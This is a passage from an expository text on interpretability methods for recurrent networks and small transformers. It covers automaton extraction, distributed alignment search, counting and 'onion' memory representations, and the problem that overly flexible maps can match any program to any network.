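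The code MIPS extracts from lattices comes closest to a readable state map, because MIPS produces a formula that turns the hidden vector into integers. But the variables depend on the choice of axes, as the two programs for the sum of the last five numbers showed. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, place MIPS among the methods that find a program sufficient for a network's behavior without relating it to the network's internal mechanisms. This seems too strict, since MIPS reads its variables from the hidden vectors. However, MIPS only checks that the program's outputs are right, and never changes a hidden vector to see whether the network responds as the program would.

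### Reading the state and swapping it

Decoding is a simple test that goes beyond outputs. The experimenter runs the network on many strings, labels each hidden vector with the automaton's state after that string, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector. If a linear classifier succeeds on new strings, the vector contains the automaton's state in an accessible form. In the modulo-four network, such a classifier would recover both p and q, but it would not show that q has no effect on the output.

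Decoding can also mislead when a variable correlates with the right quantity. Grant and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 units to count, and the activity of two units visibly followed the count. When they copied the values of those two units from one sequence into another, the network's behaviour matched the copied count only 40 per cent of the time, and its errors followed no consistent pattern.

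Swapping one variable while leaving the others alone tests whether the network uses the information. Replacing an RNN's whole hidden state after one string with its hidden state after another is only another comparison of outputs. Future outputs depend only on the hidden state and the coming symbols, so after the swap the network must behave exactly as if it had read the other string.

A variable is rarely confined to a few units, so Grant and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed. It works as follows:

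1. Run the network on a target sequence and a source sequence, and take one hidden vector from each.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix Q, chosen so that the variable of interest should occupy the first few coordinates.
3. Replace those coordinates of the target with the source's, rotate back, and let the network continue from the result.
4. Check whether the outputs are what the hypothesized program would produce after the same change to its variable.

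The network's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only Q so that step 4 succeeds as often as possible. The final score is the success rate on new pairs of sequences. Grant and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 swaps.

### Counting variables in GRUs and LSTMs

In their task, the network reads between 1 and 20 items, then a trigger symbol, and must produce the same number of responses followed by an end symbol. They compared two programs, both of which record whether the trigger has appeared. "Up-Down" keeps one count, which rises with each item and falls with each response. "Up-Up" counts the items and the responses separately and stops when the counts are equal.

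The two programs predict different results after a swap. Suppose the target sequence has had five items and one response, so four responses remain, and the source sequence has had two items so far. Under Up-Down, swapping the count should make the network give two more responses. Under Up-Up, the swap changes the item count from five to two and leaves the response count at one, so the network should give only one more response.

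The programs also differ in their redundant states. Up-Up distinguishes the state after five items and one response from the state after six items and two responses, although both require four more responses, while Up-Down treats them as the same state. L* would extract the same automaton from either kind of network.

Grant and colleagues trained five networks with 128 units for each setting. The items and responses were different symbols in one version of the task and the same symbol in the other. The table gives the success rates for swaps with a rotation and with a more general linear map, whose axes need not be at right angles.

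| Network | Swapped variable | Different symbols, rotation | Different symbols, linear map | Same symbol, rotation | Same symbol, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Count (Up-Down) | 95% | 99% | 37% | 99% |
| GRU | Item count (Up-Up) | 48% | 92% | 25% | 97% |
| LSTM | Count (Up-Down) | 99% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| LSTM | Item count (Up-Up) | 54% | 98% | 86% | 98% |

With different symbols, rotations clearly favor Up-Down. However, the count is not a set of discrete states. In the GRUs, the success rate for swaps fell smoothly as the counts grew larger or farther apart. Wider GRUs scored higher than narrow ones. During training, the success rate for swaps rose at about the same time as accuracy on the task, so these networks seem to have learned a single count early. In contrast, the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe first memorized its training strings.

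The GRUs that used the same symbol for items and responses are harder to interpret. In a plot of one GRU, the hidden states moved along a line while the network read the items, then jumped back to the start of a parallel line. They moved in the same direction along it during the responses, at a speed that depended on the number of items. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program to imitate this, but it reached only 58 per cent with a rotation.

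The more general linear map gave scores of at least 97 per cent for both programs on these GRUs. One reason is that the count in Up-Down equals the item count minus the response count, so a linear map can compute one variable from the others. But if a GRU had kept only the difference, no map could recover the item count once the responses had begun, so the high scores for Up-Up suggest that the GRUs keep some information about both counts. Grant and colleagues conclude that success with the general linear map makes it possible to control the network but is weaker evidence about which program the network runs.

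### Memory stored by size

Even a general linear map can miss what a network does. In 2024, Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*). A DFA for this task would need a state for each possible sequence, about 20 trillion in all, so it is more useful to ask how the hidden vector stores the symbol at each position.

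They first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, a set of directions in the rotated vector that holds one symbol. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighboring symbols. Both methods worked in large networks but failed in the smallest ones, even though the 48-unit and 64-unit networks repeated 95 and 97 per cent of the sequences correctly.

The small networks turned out to store every symbol in the same directions but at different sizes. The GRU's gates closed gradually as it read the sequence, so each new symbol entered with a smaller weight. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, the hidden vector after c, a, d would be

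h = e_c + 0.1 · e_a + 0.01 · e_d,

where e_c is the vector for the symbol c. The output layer picks the symbol that dominates, which is c. The network then receives c as its next input and removes e_c, which leaves a as the largest part. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. The stack described earlier stores its symbols at different scales in a similar way, except that there the most recent symbol is the largest.

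To test this, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a symbol in the hidden state, they subtracted the old symbol's vector from the new one's, multiplied the difference by the position's scale, and added the result to the state. The network should then repeat the edited sequence. The table gives the success rates by network size.

| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
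|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbors | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion edit succeeded only 21 per cent of the time in the 64-unit networks when the position-dependent terms in the scale were switched off. Neither a linear classifier nor a small feed-forward network could decode the whole sequence from the 64-unit vectors at once, but a decoder that removed the symbols one by one was almost perfect. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a small network saves space by using the onion. A separate direction for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions would take about 270 directions, while the onion needs only 30.

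In the largest networks, shown in the table's last column, both the linear edit and the onion edit work, so a successful edit doesn't establish that the network uses only that scheme. Csordás and colleagues think the onion edit works there because the large networks' gates also close in order, but more sharply.

### Transformers as a contrast

L* can also extract an automaton from a network that carries no state. Adriaensen and Maene applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to small one-layer transformers, using the vector just before the output layer in place of the hidden state. They also extended L* to Moore machines, which are like DFAs but can have more than two kinds of label.

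They trained three transformers on each of seven regular languages and recovered the exact target machine in every run for five of the languages. On strings of length 100, more than three times the training length, the extracted machines usually agreed with the transformers except where the transformers made errors. When the training data contained only strings from the language, the transformers never learned the garbage state. For the language of strings that contain only 1s, the transformer was then wrong at every tested position, and the extracted machine matched it at all of them.

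Testing on finitely many strings can miss disagreements between an extracted machine and its network. L* returned the correct parity automaton from two of the three transformers. But at the end of the long test strings, the transformers were right only 46 per cent of the time, and the extracted machines agreed with them only 50 per cent of the time. The search had compared each machine with its network on short strings, where the transformers made few mistakes.

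Adriaensen and Maene argue that a transformer that recognizes a regular language must simulate the automaton's state, and that its final vector holds that state. This is reasonable if it means only that the state can be decoded from the vector. But no function f computes the next such vector from the current one and a symbol, so the transition condition does not apply. In a one-layer transformer, later positions never read this vector. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, instead regarded transformers as stateless, trained an RNN to imitate the transformer, and ran the extraction on the RNN. As Adriaensen and Maene object, the automaton's states then correspond to regions of the RNN's vector space, not the transformer's.

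Swapping the entire vector is informative for a transformer. Grant and colleagues did this with two-layer transformers that had learned the counting task. They replaced the first layer's vector at the latest position with one from another sequence, and in 96 per cent of cases the outputs continued as if they had made no swap. The transformers appear to recompute the count at every step, adding 1 for each item and subtracting 1 for each response. Grant and colleagues also proved that a transformer needs a new attention layer for each step to pass a running state along the sequence, so two layers are far too few. An automaton with a running count can therefore match such a transformer's outputs even though no vector in the transformer carries that count forward.

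### One task, several kinds of dynamics

Recurrent networks with the same architecture and training can also differ in what they do with their hidden states. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) begins with networks of two units and four weights. Each network started at the point (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) at time 10. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak trained 10,000 of these networks and found different kinds of solutions that were all correct at time 10 but differed afterward. Some settled at a fixed point near the target, some circled past it forever, and others passed through it on the way back to zero.

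They then trained 400 networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and reports which was stronger. Some networks stored the strength of the first pulse by keeping their internal state almost still at a point that depended on that strength. In others, the state moved around a closed loop, with a different loop for each strength. The whole loop then corresponds to a single state of the automaton, so a method that treats nearby vectors as one state would split it into several. Both kinds of network performed well on the training range, but with stronger pulses and longer delays the output of a looping network began to oscillate.

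To compare the networks, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small graph by merging hidden states that had the same output and the same past and future in response to inputs. This resembles minimization, but they ran the networks for much longer than the task required, so the graphs include behavior that was not tested in training. The 400 networks for each task produced only a handful of different graphs, and a classifier could partly predict a network's graph from its activity during the ordinary task. An earlier study of thousands of RNNs found that the dynamics were largely the same across networks. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to their choice of tasks and their use of unexpected inputs.

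### The objection from flexible maps

All of these tests use a map to relate hidden vectors to a program's variables, and a flexible enough map can relate almost anything to anything. Suppose that a parity network gives every string a different hidden vector. For any automaton that computes parity, minimal or not, we can define α(h(u)) as the automaton's state after u. No two strings share a vector, so α is well defined and both conditions hold. The network then has a state map onto machines that count modulo 4, 6 and 100. Only strings that share a hidden vector can rule out a machine, as they do in the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe, where thousands of pairs had merged.

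Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result that also covers swaps. It concerns causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search. In this theory, a program describes a network if changes to the program's variables have the same effects as matching changes inside the network. They showed that if the map between program and network can be any function, then any network matches any program under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different activations.

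Their experiments on feed-forward networks and language models show that this is a practical problem. In untrained language models, flexible maps reached a perfect score on the task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something. They could also match the same task to small trained models that were unable to solve it. An earlier study of a simpler task had found that the first layer matched the program best, but that pattern disappeared with more flexible maps.

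The usual reply is to limit the map, for instance to rotations or linear maps. This is a substantial restriction. Even the general linear map of Grant and colleagues did not fit their third program well, reaching 72 per cent on GRUs trained with different symbols and 89 per cent on those trained with the same symbol. Sutter and colleagues also point out that limiting the map assumes something about how networks store information. The small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues violate the assumption of linearity, so someone who allowed only linear maps would have wrongly concluded that those networks store no symbols by position.

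There is no settled rule for how much flexibility to allow, but controls can show how much evidence a given map provides. One can run the same search on an untrained network, or with a rival program, and see whether the score drops. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so the complexity a map needs may be more informative than whether one exists. For finite automata, a strict choice is to assign each hidden vector to the nearest of a few fixed centers. With four centers, the modulo-four network meets both conditions exactly, but no map onto the modulo-100 machine is possible.

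Another option is to limit the map in the opposite direction, from the program's variables to the hidden vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, do this with a method called DISCOVER. In their main example, one GRU reads a list of letters and compresses it into a single vector E, and a second GRU produces the reversed list from E. They try to replace the first GRU with the formula

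E = W(f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …) + b.

Here f_i is a vector for the i-th letter and r_i a vector for its position. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and W and b are a fixed matrix and vector. McCoy and colleagues fit the formula to the first GRU's vectors, pass its output to the second GRU, and check whether that GRU still reverses the list. They report that networks of several kinds, including recurrent ones, behaved nearly the same after the replacement. The formula has only one vector per letter and one per position, so it can't memorize each list separately.

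The onion representation also has this form, with each position's scales as its position vector, because the products in an entrywise multiplication of two vectors are a subset of those in ⊗. A simple formula can therefore give the hidden vector from the symbols even when no linear map recovers the symbols from the hidden vector.
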